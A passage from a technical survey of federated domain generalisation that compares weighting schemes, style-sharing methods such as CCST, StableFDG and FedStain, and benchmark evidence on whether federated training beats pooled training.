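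Equal weights can be a poor substitute for the agnostic objective even when the sites are the same size. Mohri and colleagues construct two sites where all inputs look the same. The label is always 1 at the first site, and 0 or 1 equally often at the second. The equally weighted model gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and its loss at the second site is 0.84. The agnostic model gives it a probability of 1/2, which lowers the highest loss to 0.69. More data would not remove this difference. But the agnostic model also raises the loss at the first site from 0.29 to 0.69.

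At each step, the training algorithm updates the model to reduce the weighted loss, raises each $\lambda_k$ in proportion to the loss at site $k$, and moves the weights back to the nearest permitted mixture. This version takes only one local step per round, but a successor called DRFA allows several, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*. Their own method also accounts for the possibility that a site's few cases misrepresent its patients, by training against the worst distribution within a chosen distance of each site's data.

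The agnostic objective protects a new hospital only if its data resembles a mixture of the training sites' data, such as 70% from A and 30% from C. For any other hospital, Mohri and colleagues' bound on the loss includes an extra term, which grows with the distance between the hospital's data and the nearest such mixture. Like the bound for SWAD, theirs is uninformative if the new hospital's images can be perfectly distinguished from the training images.

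Mohri and colleagues' bound also includes a term for the noise from small sites. This term grows with $\sqrt{s/n}$, where $n$ is the total number of cases and $s = \sum_k \lambda_k^2/(n_k/n)$ is the skewness. In the three-hospital example, skewness is 1 for size weights, 12.5 for equal weights and 100 if all the weight is on C, which makes the noise term as large as if there were only C's 100 cases instead of 10,000. To limit this, they suggest a penalty that keeps $\lambda$ near the size weights. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) deals with the same problem on phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples each, by grouping them into larger domains.

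In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, treating the 413 people with doctorates as one domain and the 32,148 without as another. The agnostic model raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5%, but lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. In another experiment, they trained a language model on documents and film dialogue. Agnostic training reduced its perplexity (a measure of error in predicting words) on documents from 97 to 86, but increased it on dialogue from 63 to 78. All the test domains had supplied training data, so these experiments show the trade-off between participating sites but not how the model performs at unseen ones.

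### Generalization Adjustment

Agnostic learning can go wrong if one site has unreliable labels. Its loss stays high whatever the model does, so its weight keeps rising. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Generalization Adjustment*, instead compare the shared model with what each site could achieve alone. They define the generalisation gap at site $i$ as

$$G_i(w) = F_i(w) - F_i(w_i^*),$$

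where $w_i^*$ is the site's own best model. Their objective adds the variance of these gaps to the weighted loss:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_K,\,a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i F_i(w) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(G_1(w),\dots,G_K(w)), \qquad w=\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i w_i.$$

The weights $a_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. The second term, a regulariser with strength $\beta$, penalises a model that performs much worse at some sites than at others. In the three-hospital example, the gaps are 0.006, 0.396 and 1.786 at $w=0.11$, and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at $w=1.00$, so their variance falls from 0.58 to 0.06.

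A federation can't easily optimise the models and the weights together, so Generalization Adjustment (GA) divides the work. The sites train the models as usual, and the server changes the weights to make the gaps more equal:

1. The server starts with equal weights.
2. At the start of round $r$, each site measures the shared model's loss on its own data. It subtracts the loss that its local model had reached at the end of the previous round, which gives an estimate of $G_i$.
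3. Each site trains locally, then sends its model and its gap to the server.
4. The server calculates the average gap $\mu$ and updates each weight to
$$a_i' = a_i + d_r\,\frac{G_i-\mu}{\max_j(G_j-\mu)}.$$
5. It sets any negative weights to zero, rescales the weights to add up to one, and uses them to average the models.

The step $d_r$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks steadily towards zero over the 40 rounds. Suppose the first gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.3. The weights start at one third each and change by −0.033, −0.017 and +0.050, to 0.300, 0.317 and 0.383. Giving the third site more weight should bring the shared model closer to that site's model and reduce its gap.

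Gaps of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006 would produce the same change, because the formula divides by the largest deviation. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed step could make the weights unstable late in training, when the gaps are small. The formula can also give more weight to sites with the noisiest data, because a model can fit a site's 100 cases almost perfectly, which makes that site's gap look large.

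The theoretical case for GA rests on a bound for an unseen domain $T$. The bound contains a weighted sum of the sites' gaps and their distances from $T$. The ideal weights would favour sites close to $T$, but nobody knows which sites those are. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the weights that equalise the gaps are a good approximation. This assumption can fail. For example, if the new hospital resembles A, equalising the gaps moves the model in the wrong direction.

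They tested GA by leaving out one domain at a time on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraInc, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. These are the accuracies on unseen domains for FedAvg with three kinds of weights:

| Weights | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraInc | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 82.3% | 64.1% | 42.9% | 63.1% |
| Equal | 82.4% | 64.6% | 44.4% | 63.8% |
| GA | 83.6% | 65.3% | 46.3% | 65.1% |

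Switching from size-based to equal weights alone added 0.7 points, about a third of the total gain. The result doesn't depend much on the initial step, since values from 0.01 to 0.2 gave averages between 64.6% and 65.1%. Zhang and colleagues also combined GA with eight other federated methods, and it raised the average for all of them, by 1.2 to 2.3 points. On DomainNet, a larger dataset with six domains, GA raised FedAvg's average from 57.3% to 60.2%.

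GA raised FedAvg's score by six points on DomainNet's sketches but lowered it by 1.5 on DomainNet's real photographs and by 1.2 on the cartoons in PACS. *FedSemiDG* (2025) later adapted GA to medical images with few labels. It estimates the gap indirectly and also starts from equal weights.

These results are better evidence about unseen domains than the agnostic experiments are. But Zhang and colleagues compared GA only with other federated methods, so their gains show that the choice of weights matters within a federation. They don't show that federation beats pooled training.

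### Choosing the weights with pooled data

A party with the pooled data and site labels can use any of these weights. To weight the hospitals equally, it can draw the same number of cases from each one for every batch. A batch of 30 would contain ten cases from each of A, B and C, so training would use each of C's cases 90 times as often as each of A's. On average, every step then follows the gradient of the equally weighted objective. Balanced sampling also avoids the problem of unequal numbers of local steps.

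Group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, is the pooled equivalent of agnostic federated learning. It has the same worst-case objective, with groups of training examples in place of sites. The algorithm also raises the weight of groups with high loss as training proceeds, and it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

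Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM and balanced sampling on three tasks where a misleading clue works for most examples but fails for a small group. In one of these, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and the smallest group is 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. The table gives test accuracy on whichever group did worst.

| Task | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
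| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points with Group DRO. Its gains also depended on regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or stopping early. A large network can fit every training example, and then all groups have almost no training loss, whatever their weights. On CelebA with standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, ERM scored 37.8% and Group DRO scored 86.7%. Reweighting the sites of a federation may likewise do little if one model can fit all their data.

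All the groups in these tests had appeared in training. On unseen domains, Group DRO has done worse than ERM. In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, it averaged 65.5% over seven data sets, against 67.0% for ERM. Most of the difference came from DomainNet, where Group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports a similar result over five data sets, with 60.9% for Group DRO and 63.3% for ERM. DomainNet includes crude line drawings, and Group DRO may give too much weight to such hard domains. Agnostic federated learning has the same objective, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on unseen domains.

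If a federated model with equal weights beats a pooled model that samples cases at random, the weights alone might explain the difference, so the result doesn't show that federation itself helps. A fair test would use the same weights in both models. Different weights may also put federation at a disadvantage when the baseline is the pooled ERM in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite. Qiao and Low (2024) note in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that this baseline draws equal amounts of data from each domain at every step. Standard FedAvg weights the same domains by size.

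## Methods that pass domain information between sites without pooling the data

Methods such as Generalization Adjustment change each site's weight in the average, but every site still trains only on its own images. A site with a single domain can't compare domains, as CORAL and similar centralised methods require. It also gains little from methods that mix domains, such as MixStyle, which blends the feature statistics of two images to create intermediate styles.

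*StableFDG* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested MixStyle on PACS in three arrangements. Average accuracy on unseen domains was 76.5% with 30 sites holding one domain each, 80.3% with 30 sites each holding a mixture of domains, and 82.4% with pooled data. Plain FedAvg improved about as much with mixed sites, from 72.6% to 77.0%, so isolating the domains also hurt ordinary local training.

Several methods therefore send a summary of each domain, or give all sites a common target, and leave the images where they are.

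### Image spectra

FedDG, which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for outlining structures in medical images, sends part of each image's Fourier transform. The transform describes an image $x$ as a sum of waves,

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = A\,e^{i\varphi},$$

where the amplitude $A$ gives the strength of each wave and the phase $\varphi$ gives its position. The phase carries most of the outlines, while the amplitudes of the longest waves mostly reflect brightness, contrast and colour.

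In FedDG, the sites put the amplitude spectra of their images into a shared bank. During local training, a site mixes an image's amplitude with one from the bank, $A' = (1-\lambda)A + \lambda A_{\text{other}}$. It keeps the image's own phase and transforms the result back into an image, which shows the same anatomy but looks partly like a scan from another hospital's scanner. FedDG also trains the model so that a training step on the original images lowers the loss on the altered ones.

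FedDG reveals more than a summary of each site, because each amplitude spectrum it shares comes from an individual image. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2021) object in *Federated Learning with Domain Generalization* that the amplitudes contain enough information about an image's class to train a classifier. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021) add in *Collaborative Semantic Aggregation and Calibration for Federated Domain Generalization* that the bank of spectra increases communication and the risk of a leak.

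### Style statistics

*Federated Domain Generalization for Image Recognition via Cross-Client Style Transfer*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, presents CCST, in which each site sends a much shorter summary. A pre-trained network turns each image into 512 channels, which are grids of numbers that show where certain visual patterns occur. Each site calculates the mean and standard deviation of every channel over all its images, which gives a style vector of 1,024 numbers. The server collects these vectors and sends them to all sites before training begins.

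Each site then restyles its own images. If $F$ is a channel of a local image and $(\mu_s, \sigma_s)$ are the other site's statistics, the new channel is

$$F' = \sigma_s\,\frac{F-\mu(F)}{\sigma(F)} + \mu_s.$$

For example, if a channel of the image has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other site's statistics for that channel are mean 5 and standard deviation 2, a value of 3 becomes 7. A decoder network turns the altered channels back into an image. A site that has only photographs can then also train on versions of them that look like paintings or cartoons.

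On PACS, CCST scored 86.5%, against 82.4% for FedAvg and 83.2% for FedDG. Its gain over FedAvg was largest on sketches, where accuracy rose from 73.6% to 82.9%, and it had no gain on cartoons. On OfficeHome, whose domains differ less in style according to Chen and colleagues, the average gain was 1.6 points.

They argue that nobody could rebuild a data set from a style vector, because its 1,024 numbers don't record where anything is in an image and different data sets can produce the same vector. Their attempts to reconstruct images with a generative network also failed. This is good evidence that one kind of attack doesn't work, but others might. A style vector also necessarily reveals something about the site, such as how its images typically look.

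StableFDG uses style statistics inside the model while it trains. In each round, every site sends the averages and variances of its channel means and standard deviations, and the server passes them to one other site. That site gives half of each batch the borrowed style. It also copies some images' features and exaggerates their styles using

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \alpha(\mu - \bar\mu),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the batch average and $\alpha = 3$, and it treats the standard deviations in the same way. A channel mean of 1.2 in a batch with an average of 1.0 would become 1.8. The aim is to cover styles that no training site has. A further component, an attention module, emphasises parts of an image that resemble other images of the same class.

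With one domain per site, StableFDG beat FedAvg by 10.1 points on PACS, but by only 1.5 to 2.1 points on three other data sets. Park and colleagues reran CCST in the same setting. It beat FedAvg by 1.5 points on PACS but did worse on the other three data sets. On a collection of digits, it scored 72.4% and FedAvg scored 81.1%. Each of their 30 sites had much less data than each of the three sites in Chen and colleagues' test, and only ten took part in each round, so CCST's advantage seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

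Park and colleagues argue that style statistics contain no label information, because images cluster by domain in these statistics regardless of label. But the clustering shows only that the domain strongly affects the statistics. If a hospital's tumour slides are darker than its healthy ones, the average colour of all its slides reveals something about how many of them show tumours.

### Stain statistics for pathology

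Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *FedStain*, apply a similar idea to tissue slides but replace the mean and standard deviation with two measures of a distribution's shape. For a channel with values $x$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, these are

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

The skewness $S$ measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the kurtosis $K$ measures how heavy its tails are. Stain intensities had a skewness of 0.41 at one hospital and −0.90 at another, a difference that means and variances would not show. In each round, the sites calculate these values for a sample of their images (10% in the main experiments), and the server sends them to the other sites.

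The published algorithm standardises a channel, multiplies it by a mixture of the local and borrowed kurtosis, and adds a mixture of the local and borrowed skewness. This scaling and shifting changes the distribution's mean and spread but not its skewness or kurtosis, so the altered images don't take on the shape of the other hospital's stain distribution. In a test on slides from four scanners, this version scored 88.1%, compared with 84.7% using means and standard deviations, but the gain may come from stronger changes in brightness and contrast.

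On slides from the five Camelyon17 hospitals, FedStain averaged 94.9% at the unseen hospital. The best rival federated method scored 91.0% and FedAvg scored 67.2%. However, training lasted only three rounds. FedProx differs from FedAvg only in a penalty for moving far from the shared model, yet it scored 87.6%. This 20-point gap suggests that FedAvg was far from fully trained or that results varied a lot between runs. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the pooled data.

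### A shared reference distribution

FedADG, the method that Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose, sends no statistics of the data. Instead, all sites make their features resemble those from a shared generator, a small network that turns random noise into artificial features:

1. The server sends each site a feature extractor, a classifier and the generator.
2. The site gives the generator random noise and a class label, and gets artificial features for that class.
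3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generated features from the features of the site's real images.
4. The site adjusts the feature extractor so that the discriminator mistakes real features for generated ones, while also training it to classify the images correctly.
5. The site updates the generator and returns everything except the discriminator, which never leaves the site. The server averages what it receives.

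If $R$ is the distribution of the generated features, and $A$ and $B$ are the feature distributions at two hospitals, then for any proper distance,

$$\text{dist}(A,B) \le \text{dist}(A,R) + \text{dist}(B,R).$$

If two hospitals' features are both close to the reference, they are also close to each other, although neither hospital has seen the other's data. FedADG aligns each class separately, which matters when sites have different class mixes. If pneumonia is five times as common at one hospital as at another, their overall feature distributions should differ, and forcing them to match could make diagnoses less accurate.

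Zhang and colleagues say that the reference distribution moves towards the centre of the sites' features during training. Their generator loss doesn't clearly have this effect, because it rewards features that the discriminator already classifies as generated. Still, removing the generator and discriminator lowered average accuracy by more than three points, so the alignment seems to help. As for privacy, the server receives only network weights, but one of the networks models what each class's features look like.

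### Limits on what the features encode

FedSR, which Nguyen, Torr and Lim introduced in 2022, sends nothing beyond the model. Each site adds two penalties to its usual loss:

$$F_k(w) + \alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 + \alpha_2\, I(x; z \mid y).$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector the model computes from image $x$, and $y$ is the label. The first penalty keeps the features small. The second is the mutual information between the image and the features given the label, which measures how much information the features contain about the image beyond its class. A feature that records the colour of a hospital's stain adds to this penalty, so the model should drop it unless it helps enough with classification.

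The mutual information is hard to calculate, so FedSR minimises an upper bound on it, which is the average divergence between an image's feature distribution and a reference distribution for its class. Like FedADG, FedSR pulls all sites' features for a class towards a common target, but it doesn't need a discriminator. FedSR's penalties can remove details that would be useful at a new hospital.

Park and colleagues tested FedSR with one domain per site. It beat FedAvg by 2.7 points on PACS and by about half a point on two other data sets, but did slightly worse on OfficeHome. They had tuned FedSR's penalties for this setting, so poor tuning probably does not explain the small gains.

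In the method from Yuan, Ma and colleagues, the sites also share only models. The server combines these models layer by layer, giving a layer more weight the further it is from the average. If three sites' layers are at distances 1, 1 and 2, their weights are 25%, 25% and 50%. Each site then uses its data to help align the combined model's features with those of a local model. The extra weight preserves an unusual domain's influence on the combined model, but it also favours a site whose model is unusual because of bad data.

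### Adapters and unlabelled sites

*FedSDAF* starts from a large pre-trained vision transformer and trains only small added modules, called adapters. Each site has a private adapter for its own domain and a copy of a shared adapter, and the server averages the shared copies from all sites. During local training, the two adapters learn to match each other's predictions, so some of what the private adapter has learned can reach other sites through the shared one. The estimated communication is about 2.3 MB per site per round.

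The idea came from the unexpected result that an adapter trained only on PACS's art paintings scored higher on sketches (97.1%) than one trained on other sketches (94.9%). The paper argues that an adapter can't rely on brushstrokes to classify sketches, so it must learn what defines a class. But the adapter's training included no sketches, so nothing in it forced the adapter to stop relying on brushstrokes. A more likely explanation is that the pre-trained network could already recognise sketches, and training on paintings disturbed this ability less than training on sketches did.

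*FedUDG* deals with sites that have images but no labels. The labelled sites train a classifier together with a set of anchors, which are reference directions in feature space, one for each class. An unlabelled site receives a slowly changing average of recent models and uses it to propose labels for its images. The site accepts a label only if the classifier gives that label for two altered versions of the image, the anchors give the same label, and all three predictions are confident and similar. The server limits the unlabelled sites' combined weight to one half, and these sites can't change the anchors.

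One experiment used labelled images from three PACS domains and unlabelled images from six DomainNet domains, with the fourth PACS domain left unseen. FedUDG averaged 86.6%, against 83.1% without the unlabelled sites. Near the end of training, the sites accepted about 81% of the unlabelled images, and 91% of the accepted labels were correct. The gain illustrates the benefit of access to more data. However, DomainNet has its own sketches, paintings and photographs, so the "unseen" PACS domain often resembled one of the unlabelled sites.

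*FedUDG* also tested how differential privacy affects accuracy. This formal guarantee means that adding or removing one training image can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. To provide it, each site limits every image's influence on an update and adds random noise. With $\varepsilon = 16.9$, a very weak guarantee that permits a factor of more than 20 million, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 56.7%. With $\varepsilon = 5.7$, it fell to 24.5%, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven classes. The paper points out that methods such as CCST typically offer no such guarantee, and that a server may be able to reconstruct training records even from ordinary model updates.

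### Stronger pre-trained backbones

All these methods start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large collection of images. The choice of backbone can matter more than the choice of federated method. With AlexNet, an early image network, FedADG beat FedAvg by 5.4 points on PACS. Replacing AlexNet with the newer ResNet-18 raised plain FedAvg's score by 8.8 points.

Raha, Adhikary and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Federated Domain Generalization*, compared newer backbones and larger pre-training datasets. Their best average accuracies were 92.6% on PACS and 84.5% on OfficeHome, well above the scores of CCST and StableFDG with ResNets. Some of the newer networks beat ResNets that had more weights. Backbones pre-trained to fill in hidden patches of images did better than those pre-trained on labels.

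Pre-training also makes it harder to tell which domains are unseen. Chen and colleagues note that all methods did similarly well on PACS's photographs because the backbone had already been trained on photographs. Hundreds of millions of web images probably include many sketches and cartoons too, so if a backbone trained on them is accurate on sketches, that accuracy may come more from pre-training than from federated training.

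The table shows how much the FedAvg baseline varies between papers on PACS. Each score is the average over the four unseen domains.

| Proposed method | Backbone | Training sites | FedAvg | Proposed method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedADG | AlexNet | 3 | 69.1% | 74.5% |
| FedADG | ResNet-18 | 3 | 77.9% | 82.3% |
| StableFDG | ResNet-18 | 30, one domain each | 72.6% | 82.7% |
| StableFDG | ResNet-18 | 30, mixed domains | 77.0% | 83.8% |
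| FedUDG | ResNet-18 | 3 labelled, 6 unlabelled | 82.2% (labelled sites only) | 86.6% |
| CCST | ResNet-50 | 3 | 82.4% | 86.5% |

Even when every model is a ResNet-18, FedAvg's score ranges from 72.6% to 82.2%, depending on the number of sites, how the data is split between them and the training setup. This range is wider than most of the other methods' gains over FedAvg, so comparing scores from different papers can't show which method is best.

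### Comparisons with centralised methods

Four of the papers also report results for centralised training on PACS:

| Federated result | Centralised result | Same backbone? | Centralised figures rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedADG, 74.5% | JiGen, 73.4% | Yes, AlexNet | Probably copied |
| StableFDG with mixed sites, 83.8% | StableFDG on pooled data, 84.9% | Yes, ResNet-18 | Yes |
| CCST, 86.5% | EoA, 88.6% | Probably, ResNet-50 | Probably copied |
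| FedSDAF, 98.5% | SWAD, 90.4% | Not stated | Not stated |

FedADG beat JiGen, which trains a model to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images, by 1.1 points. FedADG did better on sketches and art but worse on cartoons and photographs. Zhang and colleagues say all methods used the same pre-trained network, but do not say whether they reran the centralised ones. Several of the centralised scores end in a zero at the second decimal place, which suggests they come from papers that rounded to one decimal. If so, tuning and training length may also differ between methods. The PACS comparison also leaves out RSC, which was the best centralised method with AlexNet on another data set, VLCS. With ResNet-18, FedADG was 0.6 points behind the best centralised method.

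Park and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because it runs the same method in pooled and federated training, with the same backbone and otherwise the same settings. StableFDG scored 84.9% with pooled data, 83.8% with mixed sites and 82.7% with one domain per site. Its federated version with mixed sites beat pooled MixStyle (82.4%) and pooled DSU (83.3%), another method that varies image styles. The pooled StableFDG result shows that this advantage comes from StableFDG's own techniques rather than from federation, since they work even better on pooled data.

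CCST alone scored two points below EoA, a centralised method that combines weight averaging with an ensemble. It overtook EoA, reaching 90.5%, only after Chen and colleagues added Tent, a domain adaptation method that adjusts the model using unlabelled images from the test domain. EoA was tested without such adaptation.

FedSDAF's eight-point lead over SWAD is the largest, but it is hard to interpret. The paper lists the backbones of the federated methods it compares against but not SWAD's, and it doesn't specify what data its own vision transformer was pretrained on. On PACS, the model still scored 93.3% with every FedSDAF component removed, 2.9 points above SWAD, so over a third of the lead there existed without the new method. On OfficeHome, the stripped-down model scored a point below SWAD. The results table also appears to contain errors. SWAD's four PACS scores average 90.1%, not the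 90.4% listed, and two federated methods have identical scores in all four VLCS domains.

Neither FedStain nor FedUDG has a centralised comparison, and none of the four comparisons above includes a tuned pooled ERM model. This gap is serious because pooled ERM did so well in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. If pooled ERM with AlexNet scored 75% on PACS under the same tuning, for example, FedADG would still beat JiGen, but a hospital group with pooled data would do better with ERM, the simplest method available.

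When a federated method beats a specific centralised method, it shows that federated training can match that method's result with a particular backbone and set-up. This is useful to hospitals that can't pool their data, since it suggests they needn't lose much performance. To show that federated training itself generalises better, the federated method would also have to beat tuned pooled ERM and a pooled version of itself, both with the same backbone. Independent retests such as Bai and colleagues' benchmark are also valuable because they tune all methods under common rules.

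## Benchmark results with the same training data on both sides

To test whether federated training itself generalises better, researchers have to train a federated model and a pooled model on the same data and test both on the same unseen domains. Other differences between the two models can easily produce a gap of several points, so a fair comparison also matches the amount of computing, the tuning and the method for choosing the final model.

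### What both sides need to share

Computation is the hardest of these to match. Suppose 100 sites hold 1,000 images each and train in batches of 32. In one pass over the data, each site takes 32 steps and a pooled model takes 3,125, although federated and pooled training both process 100,000 images in total. Raising the pooled batch size to 3,200 would equalise the number of steps, but very large batches often generalise worse, as in the experiments with local SGD. No single choice is right, so a careful comparison involves tuning the pooled model's batch size and training length.

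Each side also needs its own step size. Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Privacy*, tuned pooled training and FedAvg separately on five data sets. On four of them, the best step size for FedAvg was 3 to 32 times that for pooled training. A shared step size would have put one method at a disadvantage.

How the final model is chosen can also change the result. In *Feature Diversification and Adaptation for Federated Domain Generalization*, Yang, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out that the original papers on competing federated methods chose their models using data from the test domain. They reran those methods with validation data from the training domains only. Several then scored below FedAvg on one or more domains of VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, and most brought no significant improvement on OfficeHome. Yang and colleagues were promoting their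 own method, but they used the competitors' public code.

The federated and centrally trained models also need the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), because augmentation can make sites more alike. *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation* (Back de Luca, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with sites that each hold handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. A site at 0° and a site at 15° have no angles in common. If both add a random rotation of up to 30° in either direction, their ranges of angles overlap by 75%. If only the federated model uses such augmentation, nobody can tell whether its advantage comes from federation or from the augmentation.

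### Two misleading wins for federation

In the MERGE study, federation seems to win clearly on the Alzheimer's data. Casella and colleagues trained models on brain scans, on tabular data such as age and a genetic risk factor, and on both together:

| Input | Pooled accuracy | Federated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Tabular data | 63.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 81.1% | 86.6% |

But the two sides used different splits, and the pooled models had a single fixed test set of about 96 people. At 81% accuracy, a test set of that size gives a standard error of four points, so the 5.5-point gap in the last row could come from which people were in the pooled test set. Casella and colleagues attribute federation's lead to the splits, and say that they did not aggressively optimise the pooled models. On their COVID-19 data, pooled training did better with images alone and with tabular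 data alone, and the two methods tied when the model used both.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues trained models to detect mind wandering, disengagement or boredom from videos of students' faces during online lessons. They treated each student as a separate site and tested the models on students who had supplied no training data. The table gives accuracy and the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

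| Data set | F1, pooled | F1, FedAvg | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 43.9% | 46.2% | 39.9% | 63.8% |
| Korea | 24.2% | 22.1% | 67.1% | 68.6% |
| Germany | 50.0% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| EngageNet | 51.4% | 57.4% | 63.3% | 63.8% |
| DAiSEE | 25.7% | 26.2% | 48.2% | 44.7% |

FedAvg had the higher F1 score on four of the five data sets, but the pooled model's training loss stayed higher than FedAvg's on all five. The pooled model's lower F1 scores may therefore reflect poor optimisation rather than worse generalisation. If FedAvg generalised better, it would do better on new students even when both models fitted the training data equally well. Bodonhelyi and colleagues suggest that averaging acted as a form of regularisation, but regularisation normally raises training loss, and FedAvg's was lower.

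The comparison is also noisy, because the test sets contained only 3 to 16 students. On the German and DAiSEE data, FedAvg had the higher F1 score but the lower accuracy. The appendix lists different pooled and federated test sets for Colorado and Korea. In the Korean data, 36 of 241 clips were positive in the pooled test set and 15 in the federated one. A model that labelled every clip positive would have an F1 score of 26% on the pooled set and 12% on the federated set. The paper links the altered split to a separate experiment on glasses, so the main comparison may not have this problem.

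### A sequence of controls

Researchers can't tell from even a well-matched comparison between FedAvg and pooled ERM which part of federated training caused the difference in results. To find out, they need to change one thing at a time. The table lists a sequence of five training runs that does this, with invented scores to show how to read it.

| Training | What it adds to the previous run | Invented score |
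|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | – | 80.0% |
| Pooled, with balanced sampling | Equal weight for each hospital | 80.5% |
| Pooled, with balanced sampling and weight averaging | Averaging within one run | 82.5% |
| Federation over shuffled data | Local steps on separate copies of the model | 83.0% |
| Federation over real domains | Each copy trains on one hospital | 82.0% |

In the full sequence, weight averaging by itself adds two points, and keeping the hospitals separate lowers the score by one. Comparing only pooled ERM with federation over real domains would show a two-point gain for federation, but not these separate effects.

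The balanced run is necessary only if the federation weights its sites equally, because ordinary pooled sampling already weights them by size. With equal weights, the shuffled sites should also draw on a balanced sample, because mixing the data would otherwise remove the extra weight on small hospitals.

### Fourteen methods on seven data sets

Bai and colleagues ran three of these five: pooled ERM, federation over evenly mixed data, and federation over separate domains. Their benchmark compares 14 methods on seven data sets, with the training data divided among 100 sites.

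ERM is the baseline, trained with the Adam optimiser both on pooled data and in the federation. Six methods come from centralised domain generalisation (IRM, Fish, Mixup, MMD, CORAL and Group DRO), and each site applies them to its own data. FedProx, SCAFFOLD and agnostic federated learning (AFL) deal with differences between sites. The other four, FedDG, FedADG, FedSR and FedGMA, are designed for federated domain generalisation. FedGMA gives more weight to the parts of an update that are consistent across sites.

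The data sets vary widely:

- Camelyon17 is the set of tumour slides that Koh and colleagues used, with the same three training hospitals.
- PACS has cartoons and sketches for training and art paintings for validation, which leaves photographs for the test.
- IWildCam has wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras, and tests on new cameras.
- Py150 is a code-completion task in which the repository's author determines the domain.
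- FEMNIST has handwritten characters from many writers.
- CelebA (hair colour in portraits) and CivilComments (abusive online comments) test subgroups of the training population, so neither has unseen domains.

To control how much the sites differ, Bai and colleagues first assign domains to sites so that the sites overlap as little as possible. They then use a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to mix the data. Let $N$ be the number of examples in a domain, $C$ the total number of sites and $m$ the number of sites assigned to that domain. Each of those $m$ sites then gets

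$$\frac{\lambda N}{C} + \frac{(1-\lambda)N}{m}$$

examples from the domain, and every other site gets only the first term, $\lambda N/C$.

Suppose a hospital has 99,000 patches and 33 of the 100 sites are assigned to it. With $\lambda=0$, each of the 33 sites gets 3,000 patches and the others get none. With $\lambda=1$, each of the 100 sites gets 990, so every site has the same mix of hospitals. With $\lambda=0.1$, the 33 sites get 2,799 each and the others get 99 each.

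Even with $\lambda=0$, 100 sites share the data from three hospitals, so many sites hold data from the same hospital. This differs from a federation of three hospitals with one site each. On IWildCam, which has more cameras than sites, each site gets all the photographs from a few cameras.

These are the results for ERM, in percent. They are accuracies, except for IWildCam, which uses an F1 score averaged over species so that rare species count as much as common ones.

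| Data set | Pooled | Evenly mixed sites ($\lambda=1$) | Mostly separate ($\lambda=0.1$) | Separate domains ($\lambda=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 90.3 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| PACS | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Py150 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| IWildCam | 34.3 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 19.6 |
| FEMNIST | 85.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| CelebA | 76.9 | 60.6 | 51.7 | 44.6 |
| CivilComments | 54.1 | 35.9 | 34.7 | 32.5 |

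Federation clearly beat pooled ERM only on Camelyon17, where it led by about 4.5 points and the standard deviation between runs was less than one point. On PACS, its lead was no larger than the variation between runs. On the other five data sets, federation over separate domains did worse than pooled training, with gaps ranging from 2 points on FEMNIST to 32 on CelebA.

### Where the Camelyon17 gain comes from

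On Camelyon17, the federated model scored 94.9% when every site had the same mix of hospitals and 94.8% when each site had data from only one hospital. These scores suggest that the gain doesn't depend on keeping the hospitals separate, though Bai and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The gain could still come from the local steps, the averaging of 100 models or the different number of training steps.

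The benchmark has no pooled run with weight averaging, so it can't separate these causes. Averaging is a plausible cause because it should help most when new images differ mainly in appearance. Bai and colleagues report equal performance for the federated and pooled models on the training hospitals. So the federated model did not simply fit the data better, whereas FedAvg seems to have done so in the mind-wandering study.

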